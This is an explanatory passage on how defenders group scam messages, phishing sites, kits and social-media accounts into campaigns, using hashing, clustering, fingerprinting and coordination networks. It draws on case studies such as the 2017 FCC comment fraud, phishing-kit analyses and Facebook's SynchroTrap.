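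Embeddings are lists of numbers rather than sets of runs, so they need a different kind of hash. *Web Phishing Net (WPN)* (2025) describes one for grouping the web addresses of phishing sites by campaign. Each of *k* random directions divides the space of possible lists in two, and the side an item falls on gives one binary digit of its hash. Ten directions produce 1,024 buckets. Two items at an angle θ fall on the same side of a random direction with probability 1 − θ/180°. For a cosine of 0.9, the angle is about 26°, and all ten digits agree 21% of the time. Using 20 independent sets of ten directions raises the chance of at least one full match to 99%, compared with 2% for items at right angles.

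### Turning matches into groups

The simplest way to form groups is to link every matching pair and put all connected texts in one group. This method is prone to chaining. One gang's parcel scam resembles another gang's, which resembles a genuine delivery notice, which resembles a shop's order confirmation, and all of them end up together. A strict threshold does not prevent this, because Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, obeys the triangle inequality, so distances can add up along a chain. If every link needs a similarity of at least 0.7, texts two links apart can have a similarity as low as 0.4, texts three links apart as low as 0.1, and texts four links apart may have nothing in common.

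Chaining is less dangerous when the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Clues in Tweets* merged two groups whenever a message in one contained the same spam web address as a message in the other. This produced 17,670 groups, only 280 of which contained more than one message. The researchers considered their method conservative and expected it to split some real campaigns. With looser links, such as similar wording, the defender can limit chaining by requiring a new member to resemble the group on average, or to resemble every member.

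Another approach is to look for dense regions. The algorithm DBSCAN builds a group around texts that have enough neighbours within a set distance, and HDBSCAN extends this to groups of differing density. Both leave isolated texts ungrouped, which suits collections where most messages belong to no campaign. K-means, an older method, requires the number of groups to be set in advance and puts every text into one of them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* used it to sort scam scripts, after which the researchers read 50 messages from each group and merged overlapping groups. This was reasonable for studying common kinds of script, but such a group can contain the work of many operators.

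Too low a threshold groups the parcel scam with Ben's genuine delivery notice, whose masked similarity is 0.20. Too high a threshold splits a campaign into several groups whenever the operator edits the script. A defender can look for a value in between by measuring how similar known independent messages are after the same cleaning and masking.

Short texts are hard to match at any threshold. Changing one word in the middle of the 21-word parcel message lowered its similarity to the original to 0.73. A six-word message has only four three-word runs, and changing its third word leaves one of them intact, for a similarity of 0.14. Unrelated people can also send identical short texts. "Hi, is this Anna?" becomes "hi is this NAME" after masking, and honest people often send that message. It is also a typical opening for a "wrong number" scam, the most common of the 12 types that Agarwal and colleagues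 identified. For these scams, the first message may provide no usable evidence of a shared script.

### The synonym-swapped comments of 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public to comment on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% of the 21.7 million it examined were unique, and that the seven most common texts made up 38%. On nine occasions more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. Exact matching was enough to show that there were organised campaigns, though some could have been ordinary letter-writing drives.

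Jeff Kao, a machine learning engineer, looked for campaigns among the comments that were not exact copies, as he describes in the HackerNoon article *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (Kao, 2017). He hashed the comments, which reduced them to 2,955,182 different texts. He did no other cleaning, because oddities in the text might reveal how someone had submitted it. He then represented each text by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar ways. Replacing a word with a synonym barely changes this average.

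Kao grouped the texts in two passes. He first used a very tight threshold to find obvious groups and removed them by searching for strings characteristic of each, which left about two million texts. He then ran HDBSCAN on a sample of 100,000 and used the result to assign the rest to a group or leave them out. He ended up with nearly 150 groups and fewer than 800,000 ungrouped texts.

The largest group in favour of repeal contained 1.3 million comments. Almost every one was unique, but they all made the same argument in the same slightly stilted tone. Kao wrote search patterns to line up their words and found that the comments were built from fixed sentence frames, with a set of interchangeable phrases for each gap. Thirteen gaps with three choices each can produce about 1.6 million different texts. The botnet spammers that Pitsillidis and colleagues studied had also filled gaps from lists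 of phrases.

Kao credited semantic clustering with the discovery and thought that ordinary string matching would have missed it. Two comments that fill most of a template's gaps with different phrases do share few runs of words. But the strongest evidence that a program had written them came from the search patterns, which match exact wording. Strangers often share an opinion about internet regulation, but they rarely use the same sentence frames and lists of phrases.

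Kao's analysis did not establish whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said They Support Ajit Pai's Plan… Were Fake* (2017) reports that Startup Policy Lab contacted a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88% of the people whose email addresses appeared on pro-repeal comments said they had not submitted them, compared with 4% for anti-repeal comments. People angry about a forged comment may have been more likely to answer, but that would apply to both sides. According to Inverse's *Fake net neutrality remarks*, BuzzFeed News later linked comments with this kind of templated wording to a company called Media Bridge, which had used identities from a data breach.

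Text analysis gave an incomplete picture of the fraud. Kao's article cast suspicion mainly on supporters of repeal, though he said he had seen suspicious campaigns on all sides, and Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC* mentions about 100,000 templated comments that he found in favour of the rules. The New York Attorney General eventually concluded that 18 million of the comments were fake. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a secret campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and that a single college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules.

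Kao also tried to estimate public opinion by reading a random sample of 1,000 of the comments that belonged to no group. Three favoured repeal, which implies that over 99% of such comments supported the rules. Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) used the same 800,000 comments to describe what Americans had told the FCC. The 99% figure is sound for people who wrote in their own words, but it leaves out everyone who sincerely signed a form letter, because the method removed repeated text whether or not the senders were real.

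### Grouping scam text by campaign since 2025

Recent systems use modern embeddings, which can group texts by subject even when their scripts differ. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) studied infostealers, malicious programs that steal passwords and that victims often install believing they are getting pirated software or a game cheat. For each of 53,896 infected computers, a language model wrote a short description of the bait, such as a cracked version of Photoshop, and Ruellan clustered the embeddings of those descriptions. The clusters followed the product, so all the baits related to the game Roblox were grouped together, whichever fake tool the victim had downloaded. The embeddings also largely ignored differences in numbers, so they work poorly when a version number distinguishes two baits.

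Ruellan then trained a classifier that recognised the product with 93% accuracy, and clustered the descriptions separately for each product. The revised system found all the large and medium-sized campaigns in the evaluation, though it merged one with another. It did worse on small campaigns. To keep up with new infections, it assigns them to existing groups instead of clustering everything again. Speed matters because campaigns that imitated software reached over 60% of their infections within ten days.

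Separating scripts by brand works when the brand itself is the lure, but it would split up a campaign like the job scam, which used several companies' names. Masking the brand would keep that campaign in one group, but it would also merge separate gangs whose scripts differ only in the company they name. Before choosing, the defender has to find out whether the brand is a part of the template that the campaign changes.

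Another way to group texts by meaning is to ask a language model to name the type of scam, but the names can vary. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-4o sort messages into known types and propose a new type for any that did not fit. For job scams it proposed "job/recruitment", "employment", "joboffer" and "jobopportunity". Grouping messages by label would have split one kind of scam into four.

*EPhishCADE* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives text a smaller role. Its system first links phishing URLs that share an IP address, weighting each link by how similar the two sites are. It then divides the resulting network into tightly connected groups. Only after that does it merge groups whose content is similar in meaning, so similar content can join existing groups but not create new ones.

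## Matching packaging: websites, kits, domains and payment details

A language model can word every scam message differently, but defenders can still compare the websites the messages link to. They can look for similarities in the sites' code, design, internet addresses, domain names and methods of collecting money or passwords.

### Comparing pages and the servers behind them

The strictest method hashes a site's HTML, images, style sheets and scripts, then calculates what share of those files also occurs on another site. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier system that grouped phishing sites this way. As with messages, changing a single character in a file hides the match.

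Comparing page structure tolerates more change. When a browser loads a page, it builds a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM, in which a login form might contain two text boxes and a button. A second system that Kang and colleagues describe reduces this tree to a count of each kind of HTML tag. The distance between two pages is the number of kinds of tag whose counts differ, divided by the number of kinds that appear on either page. Changing only the words and colours on a page doesn't affect this distance. Suppose two fake bank pages use 20 kinds of tag between them, and one page has an extra image and three extra paragraphs. Only the image and paragraph counts differ, so the distance is 2/20, or 0.1.

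Screenshots capture what the victim sees, whatever code produced it. A program can compare the images directly or extract their text, but both methods need the real page, which may be gone by the time a defender visits. Kang and colleagues began one experiment with 4,664 confirmed phishing addresses and discarded 852 because they led to error pages.

Defenders can also compare what a page's scripts do. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) groups pages by the browser functions their scripts call, for example to look up the visitor's IP address or to detect bots by timing. Renaming a script's variables does not change which functions it calls.

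Other evidence comes from a site's IP address, certificate and registration records. Two sites at one IP address use the same server or the same intermediary. Certificates, which browsers require before they treat a connection as secure, can be more informative. One certificate can cover several domains, and the applicant must prove control of each, so a single certificate for ten scam domains shows that one party controls all ten. Public logs list almost all certificates. Registration records show when a domain was registered and through which company, but often not who registered it.

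| Feature | What the operator must do to break the match | Why unrelated sites may match |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Alter one character per file; free once automated | Public code libraries, official logos |
| Tag counts | Add or rearrange elements; a little programming | Short, simple pages; the same site builder |
| Screenshots | Redesign the page, perhaps making the imitation less convincing | Both imitate the same bank |
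| Script behaviour | Replace the technique and test the page again | The same purchased code or standard anti-bot tool |
| IP address | Rent another server, or hide behind a delivery network such as Cloudflare | Shared hosting and delivery networks |
| Certificate | Request one for each domain, often free | A hosting company put several customers on one certificate |
| Registration record | Hide the owner and vary the dates and registrars | Popular registrars |

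Domain registration details can be weak evidence. Graphika's *Deepfakes Seek Deep Pockets* (2026) traced fraudulent YouTube adverts, which used doctored footage of India's finance minister to promote a fake investment scheme, to five domains. Four of these were registered between January and March 2026 through two registrars, with the owner's details hidden, but thousands of honest customers would fit that description. A better clue was a circular cyan logo that appeared as the advertiser's profile picture in screenshots of three adverts.

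Combining features helps only if the defender considers how informative each one is. Kang and colleagues' system starts from shared IP addresses and adds one point to the strength of the link between two sites for each further resemblance, such as similar page text, the same target brand or a similar reporting date. These resemblances are not equally informative, because any two criminals imitating PayPal share a target. In the five campaigns with the strongest links, every pair of linked sites also matched on server location, but this was inevitable because the system links only sites with a common IP address. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a signal may not help to separate campaigns if it always matches.

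The full system produced 891 groups from 3,812 phishing addresses, compared with 1,050 for tag counts alone. Analysts would have fewer groups to read, but some of the extra merging may have been wrong, because nobody knew which campaigns the sites belonged to.

### Following a job scam from the first message to the wallet

The job-scam study by Pitumpe and Rahmati covers more kinds of packaging than most because their system, Anansi, used a language model to pose as job-seekers and contact the scammers by text message, Telegram or WhatsApp. The study's 29,209 messages came from 7,028 phone numbers, of which 6,874 were on public reporting sites and 154 came from the researchers and people they had recruited to forward suspicious messages. Each invented job-seeker had a stored address, birth date and occupation, so the story stayed the same when one scammer passed the victim to another. The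 researchers monitored the conversations and intervened when the model sounded artificial.

Of the scammers contacted, 1,901 replied. When one sent a link, Anansi opened an account on the site, took screenshots and asked customer support where to send the deposit. This gave the researchers evidence from every stage of the fraud, so they could check whether scammers who shared a script also shared a website or a wallet.

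The first matches were in the scripts. Masking had revealed 600 copies of one opening message, and the repetition continued into the supposed training, where a sentence about a 60-minute introductory session appeared 93 times and an instruction to register a "working account" appeared in 88 conversations.

Of the 218 sites, 42 had the same homepage design. Of those 42, 24 also shared an invitation page, 23 a notification page and 15 a cashback page. The smaller numbers may mean that some operators had replaced those pages, or that Anansi did not capture every page on every site.

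The researchers traced 135 sites to 80 IP addresses. Twelve of the sites shared an address at a hosting company in Japan, and eleven shared an address belonging to Cloudflare. The Japanese group is better evidence of a common operator, because Cloudflare routinely puts unrelated customers behind one address.

The links in the messages were also an unreliable guide. One domain first displayed a maintenance notice, then sent the visitor to a different scam site each time the page reloaded, so a defender would have counted one site by comparing links but many by comparing destinations. The destinations were all subdomains of two domains at the same IP address, and each had its login page in the same place. The researchers found this by repeatedly visiting the domain with an automated browser, because a simple download would not have run the script that redirected visitors.

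Such sites contain no malicious code, so ordinary scanners have little to detect. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security products, detected only 29.6% of the 135 sites, and Google Safe Browsing detected 15.6%.

Shared wallet addresses connected sites that had different names and brands. One Bitcoin address took deposits for a site with Target's name in its domain and for two sites that used the name of the fashion retailer Ssense. A second Bitcoin address connected one of those Ssense sites to a fourth site, and an Ethereum address connected the Target site to a fifth. A defender following these addresses would group all five sites together, though no single address served them all. Another pair of sites shared both a Bitcoin and an Ethereum address, which would be very unlikely if their operators were unconnected.

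Pitumpe and Rahmati suspected that scammers also changed addresses to avoid this kind of tracing, so they asked one scammer for a payment address several times. The scammer gave a new one each time and explained that every address had "a 30-minute validity period". Two victims who receive the same address have probably met the same operation, but so may two who receive different ones. Grouping scammers by wallet would therefore split this scammer's victims into separate groups.

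Address rotation was far from universal. Across 521 interactions, Anansi collected 262 Bitcoin addresses, 205 of them distinct, and 209 Ethereum addresses, 149 of them distinct. The busiest Ethereum address received about $2.1 million over 5,090 transactions, so its owner was not replacing it every half hour. An address that busy might also belong to a payment service or money launderer with several criminal clients, in which case finding it in two scams would be weaker evidence that one gang ran both.

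### Phishing kits

Many operators use phishing kits instead of building their own websites. A phishing kit is a ready-made package containing imitation pages, code that sends stolen details to the criminal, and code that decides which visitors see the fake page. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 589 came from a public collection and 732 from a security company's daily feed, with 21 appearing in both.

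The code that selects visitors is meant to keep out security companies and search engines. In 600 kits it contained a list of IP addresses to refuse, and in 312 it looked up the visitor's internet provider. One kit rejected any provider with "University" in its name. Another 140 copied the whole site to a random location on the server, so that blocking one full web address would not block the next. But 284 kits had no evasion code.

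Criminals mostly copied these defences instead of developing them. Ousat and colleagues saw no important change in the methods over the years they studied, and 126 kits contained an identical set of evasion files with identical names. The blocklists also show signs of copying. The same two addresses, belonging to Tri-County Communications Cooperative, appeared in the blocklists of 440 kits, more than the number that blocked Google, and it is unlikely that so many criminals chose them independently.

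The researchers also compared the kits' PHP, the server code that visitors never see. For each kit, they mapped which functions call which others and how the program branches, then converted the map to an embedding and grouped similar kits. Changing a page's wording or colours doesn't affect this map. They found that 276 kits (21%) had structurally identical code, although their visible pages differed.

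These kits predate most AI website builders, and the collection includes only kits that defenders found, so it probably over-represents careless operators. Still, reuse on this scale is not unusual. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Merlo and colleagues in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit, and one by Lee and colleagues in which kits with the same landing-page script appeared on about 47 domains on average.

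### One kit, many buyers

Forty-seven domains with the same kit could belong to anywhere from one to 47 operators, because kit authors sell, rent or give away their kits, and buyers pass on copies. Suppose 20 people buy a kit and each puts up 50 pages with identical code. For any page, only 49 of the other 999 belong to the same buyer, so two pages chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of sharing an operator.

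Defenders have to separate buyers by the details each one must change. The most useful detail is the destination for stolen data, because a kit is useless to someone who never receives the passwords. Ousat and colleagues found 456 email accounts and 353 Telegram bot tokens, which are strings that let a program send messages through a particular Telegram bot. Among 22 kits imitating Bank of America, they found ten email addresses and three bots. The 17 kits in the largest near-identical group all used the same code to send out stolen data, but the destination addresses varied.

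Different destinations, like different wallets, are weak evidence of different operators, since one criminal can easily create several bots. A shared destination is stronger evidence of a link, but it isn't conclusive. Ousat and colleagues found 20 email addresses that appeared in more than one kit. Some may belong to people running several kits, and others to kit authors, who sometimes hide their own address in the code to receive a copy of what their customers steal. A defender can help distinguish the two by checking whether the address is in the settings that buyers edit or somewhere a buyer would be unlikely to look.

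Renting a kit hides more of these details. Tycoon is a phishing service that relays victims' logins to Microsoft as they type and steals both the password and the session. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes several Tycoon campaigns, one of which reached over 5,000 organisations in February 2025. When customers share a provider's servers, even a matching IP address can identify the supplier rather than the customer.

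The way an operator delivers messages can help when the page is ambiguous. In *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026) investigated four waves of fake IT-helpdesk emails that reached their own university between September 2022 and February 2023. They searched an archive of website scans for pages that looked like one of the phishing forms, then examined everything else on the same domains. They found 270 phishing sites dating back to March 2020. Of these, 164 named a target, and 93 of the 103 different targets were universities.

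The pages' similar appearance could not show that a single operator ran them, because the researchers had selected them for looking alike and anyone could have copied the plain form. They therefore looked for shared details that they had not used to find the pages. The university-themed pages had a hidden form field containing the same odd email address, and many sent their data to a file called HiTman2.php. Web searches found these two details only on academic-themed phishing pages. The researchers found no public kit with the same code, but they could not rule out one that criminals shared privately.

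The emails showed a pattern that even a private kit would not explain. Springer and colleagues collected 24 messages involving 14 German institutions. In every case the sender had used one university's remote-access network to log in to an email account at another, usually to target a third. A kit provides web pages, but not working passwords at several universities or the habit of combining them this way. The researchers concluded that the activity was consistent with one coordinated set of attacks, though not necessarily by one person. This conclusion is firmest for the German emails whose route they could check, and weaker for the Australian sites of early 2020, which they knew only from scans.

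### What AI website builders change

With an AI website builder, an operator describes a page in ordinary language and receives the code, without buying a kit. Ji and colleagues found that pages from the same model tend to look very similar. They had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, and compared 28,121 usable results with 64 real kits for the same brands. For each combination of model and brand, they measured the share of screenshots that fell into the largest group of near-identical images. That share was 73% overall, compared with 20% for the kits.

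The comparison probably exaggerates how alike criminals' AI-built pages are, because every generated page came from variations on the researchers' instructions, while the kits came from many authors over almost four years. Newer models may also behave differently, since GPT-5 was the latest model tested.

Even so, resemblance between AI-built pages is poor evidence of a common operator. The largest group contained 97.8% of the imitation Amazon pages made with GPT-4.1. If pages made by unrelated people were equally uniform, two people using that model to imitate Amazon would both produce a page in that group about 96% of the time (0.978²). For PayPal pages made with Microsoft's Phi, the least uniform model, the probability would be about 20%. A defender who found two matching pages would first need to check whether the same model had produced both.

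AI-built pages also contain less to compare. The kits' HTML averaged 28,551 tokens (words or parts of words), against 199 to 811 for the models' HTML, which left less room for a strange file name or a forgotten address. Kits often carried outdated styling commands from the old pages they had copied, which can help trace one kit to another, but the models almost never wrote such commands. Models may leave other marks, such as the emojis Netcraft found in the code comments of phishing sites, but those point to an AI tool and don't identify the person using it.

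Some website builders also make copying easier. Lovable creates and hosts a site from a written request, and anyone could copy projects made with a free account. One such project was a fake UPS page called "ups-flow-harvester". A June 2025 campaign of nearly 3,500 messages used a site based on it to collect card details and send them to Telegram. According to Proofpoint, anyone who copied the project could change the branding and the Telegram destination by typing a request, so it worked as a free phishing kit.

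Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the host or registration record of a site on a builder's own domain, because honest customers share both. Trend Micro counted 52 abusive sites on the hosting service Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify, but the host alone could not link any two of them. The builder is better placed to link sites because it holds the accounts and the requests. Lovable removed one group of hundreds of phishing domains the same week Proofpoint reported its findings, and Lovable's own safety team had already found part of the activity.

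Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* warns that criminals can also deliberately imitate a campaign by giving a model a security company's published report on it and asking for similar code. This complicates attribution, though Trend Micro thinks thorough analysis can overcome the problem. Details that reports leave out therefore deserve more weight.

An AI-built page may be only one part of a longer fraud. Netcraft has tracked a campaign against cryptocurrency owners for several years, and its operators now open with AI-generated sites, which still lead victims through further steps to a page that steals their login or wallet key. The operators often advertise these sites through fake comments on hacked WordPress sites. A defender who could no longer match the opening pages could still compare the later steps and the fake comments.

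The clearest case of AI-written sites operating as a group is AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) describe in *DV Exclusive*. They named the network as researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that helps advertisers avoid fraud. Each site appeared to be an independent lifestyle blog, but the sites published the same AI-generated articles and images, mainly slideshows about alarming topics such as strange moles, to earn money from advertising. The network came to light because its operators carelessly left the full instructions for generating this content in the sites' JavaScript, which every visitor's browser downloads.

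Those instructions are a template with blanks for the title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. They require headlines of four to seven words and paragraphs of 50 to 70 words. Pictures must look like casual phone photos, and any person in them must be a woman over 30 unless the text specifies otherwise. The instructions also contain errors, such as the stray full stop in "headlines should be .4-7 words max". Independent developers would not write the same hundreds of words with the same errors, so any sites that contained this text almost certainly used the same software.

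The code does not prove that one group ran every site, because its developer could have sold it. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* attributes the network to a single group, and the shared articles make that more likely. But Nagornov and colleagues do not publish ownership or payment records, and their company sells a product for avoiding such sites. The advertising accounts that collect the sites' revenue would be a useful check, because sites that paid into the same account would have one beneficiary, whoever wrote the software.

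Registration history could have misled a defender here. Many of the domains had lapsed after belonging to legitimate owners, including a financial blogger who had died, according to Axios. The new operators gained whatever traffic and reputation the old sites had.

Sharing articles across sites exposed the network but saved money. Each slide cost about four cents, so an article with 56 slides cost $2.24. Generating a separate version for each of 200 sites would have cost about $450.

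## Linking accounts by shared behaviour

AutoBait's operators needed only websites, but campaigns on social media need accounts, often thousands of them. Operators rarely have time to set up and run that many individually, so they create them in batches, log in to them from a limited number of machines and direct many of them at the same target. These habits leave traces that let defenders link accounts even when their posts share no wording, website or wallet.

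### What goes into an account fingerprint

Some of the traits in an account fingerprint date from sign-up, and others build up as the operator uses the account.

Every browser sends websites its version and preferred language, and scripts on a page can read other details, such as the screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Many people share any one of these details, but far fewer share the whole combination. Phones of the same model running the same software look nearly identical, so a match between two phones is weaker evidence than a match between two unusual desktop computers. A cookie, a small file that a site stores in the browser, is stronger evidence, because two accounts with the same cookie have almost certainly used the same browser. A family sharing a computer could explain four accounts with the same cookie, but is unlikely to explain 300.

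IP addresses are a less reliable signal. A university or mobile network may put thousands of users behind one address, and an operator can rent proxies, which are intermediary computers that give each account a different address.

Creation time matters mainly when many accounts are created close together, as the 575,000 dormant accounts in Meta's August report were. The start of a university term also produces bursts of sign-ups from one network, so defenders look at what else the new accounts have in common. Names and email addresses may follow one formula, such as first name, surname and four digits. Profiles may list the same employer, leave the same fields blank, or have biographies of the same length that give details in the same order.

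Sign-up traits don't help much when the operator has hijacked real people's accounts, because the victims registered separately, years earlier and on different devices. Defenders then have to rely on what the accounts do after the takeover.

### How Facebook and LinkedIn clustered accounts

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's SynchroTrap, which looked for accounts that kept acting at about the same time. One group of 450 accounts uploaded spam photos advertising diet pills. Over a week they uploaded in waves, switching among a small set of IP addresses. The uploads of 450 randomly chosen normal accounts were spread much more evenly over the week and came from many more addresses.

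Cao and colleagues thought that operators' costs and deadlines explained much of this synchrony. Machines cost money to rent or hijack, so an operator runs many accounts from a few of them. An operator who has promised a customer a thousand likes by Friday also has to make the accounts act at around the same time.

SynchroTrap represented each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", meaning something the operator could not easily vary, such as the IP address or the page receiving the likes. Two actions matched if they had the same constraint and happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap then compared two accounts over a longer period, such as a week, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts each performed ten actions and eight matched, they had 12 distinct actions between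 them and a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.

The system then merged two clusters whenever any account in one was similar enough to any account in the other, which is the linking method most prone to chaining. To limit mistakes, Facebook discarded small clusters. Its security team set the cut-off at 200 accounts after finding that nearly all accounts in larger clusters were malicious.

In one month, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples from each of the five areas where the system ran, which included page likes, Instagram follows and logins, and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts in each area were malicious. In the three areas where a comparison was possible, Facebook's other defences had caught about 13% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. These results don't measure how many malicious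 accounts SynchroTrap missed, and its cut-off excluded campaigns with fewer than 200 accounts.

The system detected hijacked accounts as well as fake ones. Of the reviewed accounts that had installed rogue apps, 28.6% were fake, while attackers had taken over 42.9% with malware and 21.4% by tricking the owners. The email provider was a poor signal, since most of the accounts used big services such as Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail.

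An operator could avoid detection by spreading out the accounts' actions, but this would slow the campaign. With a one-hour window, avoiding every match on a single page would mean leaving more than an hour between likes, however many accounts the operator owned, so 1,000 likes would take about six weeks. SynchroTrap tolerated some matches, so a careful operator could have gone faster, but the system still limited the rate of abuse.

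LinkedIn focused on sign-ups, hoping to catch fake accounts before they did anything. In *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) grouped accounts by IP address and date of registration, then judged each group as a whole. They measured patterns within the group, such as whether all the email addresses had the same arrangement of letters and digits. They also compared the group with the rest of LinkedIn's users, for example by checking whether all its names were rare.

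The second comparison matters because a company enrolling its staff could also register 30 people in an afternoon from one office address, with email addresses in one format. But the staff's names would normally be a mix of common and rare. The model had an AUC of 0.98 on held-out test data and 0.95 on out-of-sample data. Once deployed, it identified more than 250,000 fake accounts.

LinkedIn still forms groups of accounts and judges them in separate steps. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), a summary of a talk by the company, says that one person may create dozens to thousands of accounts, any of which may look legitimate at first. Social Media Today quotes LinkedIn as saying that it gives every attempted registration a risk score and that its models search for groups of accounts that "look or act similarly".

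Facebook has disclosed more about using an account's connections. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge*, targeted new fake accounts while they were still trying to connect with real users. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, described a system that judges an account partly by its neighbours. This makes the system harder to evade, because an operator controls how many friend requests a fake account sends but not how many its friends send. The system calculates more than 20,000 features of this kind for each account. Its developers estimated that it had reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by about 27% beyond what other methods achieved. Evasion is easier when an operator connects fake accounts to one another, because the operator then controls some of the neighbours too.

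Meta (2026) reported on 4 December that it had worked with police over three months to remove more than 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) quotes the company's aim of dismantling "entire ecosystems of scammers". Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) reports that 15 technology companies and police from ten countries acted together against West African scam networks in October. Outsiders can't tell from totals like these how many operators were involved or how many removals were mistakes.

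### Building a coordination network from public actions

Researchers outside the platforms cannot see an account's device or registration address, so they usually link accounts by their public behaviour. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers on the subject and found that most of these methods build a coordination network, which links accounts that behaved alike. Linked accounts may not follow each other or ever have been in contact.

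The researcher first chooses which accounts to study, often the most active, and then looks for co-actions, which are cases of two accounts doing the same thing to the same item. Examples include reposting the same post, sharing the same link, using the same hashtag, posting the same image or, on TikTok, responding to the same video. Posts with similar wording can also count as a shared item. A sequence of actions, such as five hashtags in the same order, is less likely to match by accident than one hashtag, but looking only for sequences misses looser campaigns.

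A similarity score for each pair comes next, and rare items should count for more. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, apply the TF-IDF weights and cosine similarity used for texts, with a weight per use of ln(1 + *N*/*n*) for an item that *n* of the *N* accounts used. In this invented example, three of 1,000 accounts use hashtags the following number of times:

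| | #news | #harbourvote | #ricecrisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts using it | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight per use | 1.10 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Account A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Account B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Account C | 5 | 0 | 2 |

With unweighted counts, A resembles C (0.86) more than B (0.65), because A and C both often post about the news. With weights, A's similarity to B rises to 0.90 and its similarity to C falls to 0.26. A and B share a hashtag that only ten accounts used, which is better evidence of a connection than often posting about the news.

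The researcher then usually removes weak links, often by discarding every pair of accounts below a fixed similarity, and searches the remaining network for groups whose members have more or stronger links to one another than to everyone else. Some researchers also require the two actions to occur within a set time of each other. Mannocci and colleagues list studies with limits ranging from one second to one week, so two studies of the same accounts could find very different networks.

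### Two similar pairs, one of them unremarkable

A fixed threshold is a mistake because equal similarities are not always equal evidence of coordination. Silva and colleagues show this with a dataset from a Cuban influence operation. Two pairs of accounts had hashtag similarities of about 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both. But one pair was much more active than the other, and very active accounts resemble each other even when they are independent. For example, two people who each post hundreds of hashtags about the same country's news will share most of the popular ones.

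Silva and colleagues used a null model, a statistical description of accounts that act independently, to find out how much resemblance to expect. A list with one row for each use of a hashtag, showing the account and the hashtag, illustrates the idea. Shuffling only the hashtag column keeps each account as active and each hashtag as popular as before, but removes any connection between particular accounts and particular hashtags. Any similarity that remains is due to activity and popularity.

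Real shuffling would have taken too much computing, so the researchers approximated it by drawing hashtags at random in proportion to their popularity. They repeated this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels. A pair's p-value is the share of simulated pairs at least as similar as the real pair, with one added to the numerator and denominator so that it is never zero. In the Cuban data, the median similarity of two equally active accounts under this model rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500.

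The less active Cuban pair had a p-value below 0.01, so independent accounts with the same activity would rarely be as similar. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, so independent accounts with its level of activity would almost always be at least as similar. No fixed similarity threshold could have separated the two pairs.

Two accounts can still behave in surprisingly similar ways by coincidence. In a sample of roughly 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, which is about what independent accounts would produce. Detection therefore needs evidence from several kinds of behaviour and several partners. Silva and colleagues combined evidence from reposts, hashtags and links. Their best variant multiplies a pair's three p-values together, then multiplies the results for all the accounts that share an item with the account being scored. Accounts with lower final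 products are more suspicious.

The products are useful for ranking accounts, but they aren't p-values themselves. An account with 20 partners, each with an unremarkable value of 0.5, has a product of about 0.000001. An account with a single partner at 0.00001, about the lowest value the method can give for one kind of behaviour, would look less suspicious. So the method can rank an account as more suspicious merely because it shares items with many others.

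Silva and colleagues tested it on nine collections of Twitter data from influence operations that the platform had attributed to six state actors, together with control accounts that had posted on related topics and dates. To be scored, an account needed at least ten posts containing reposts, hashtags or links, and had to have used at least ten different items of that kind that ten or more accounts shared. The results of the best variant were:

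| Operation | Campaign accounts | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 3,658 | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
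| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

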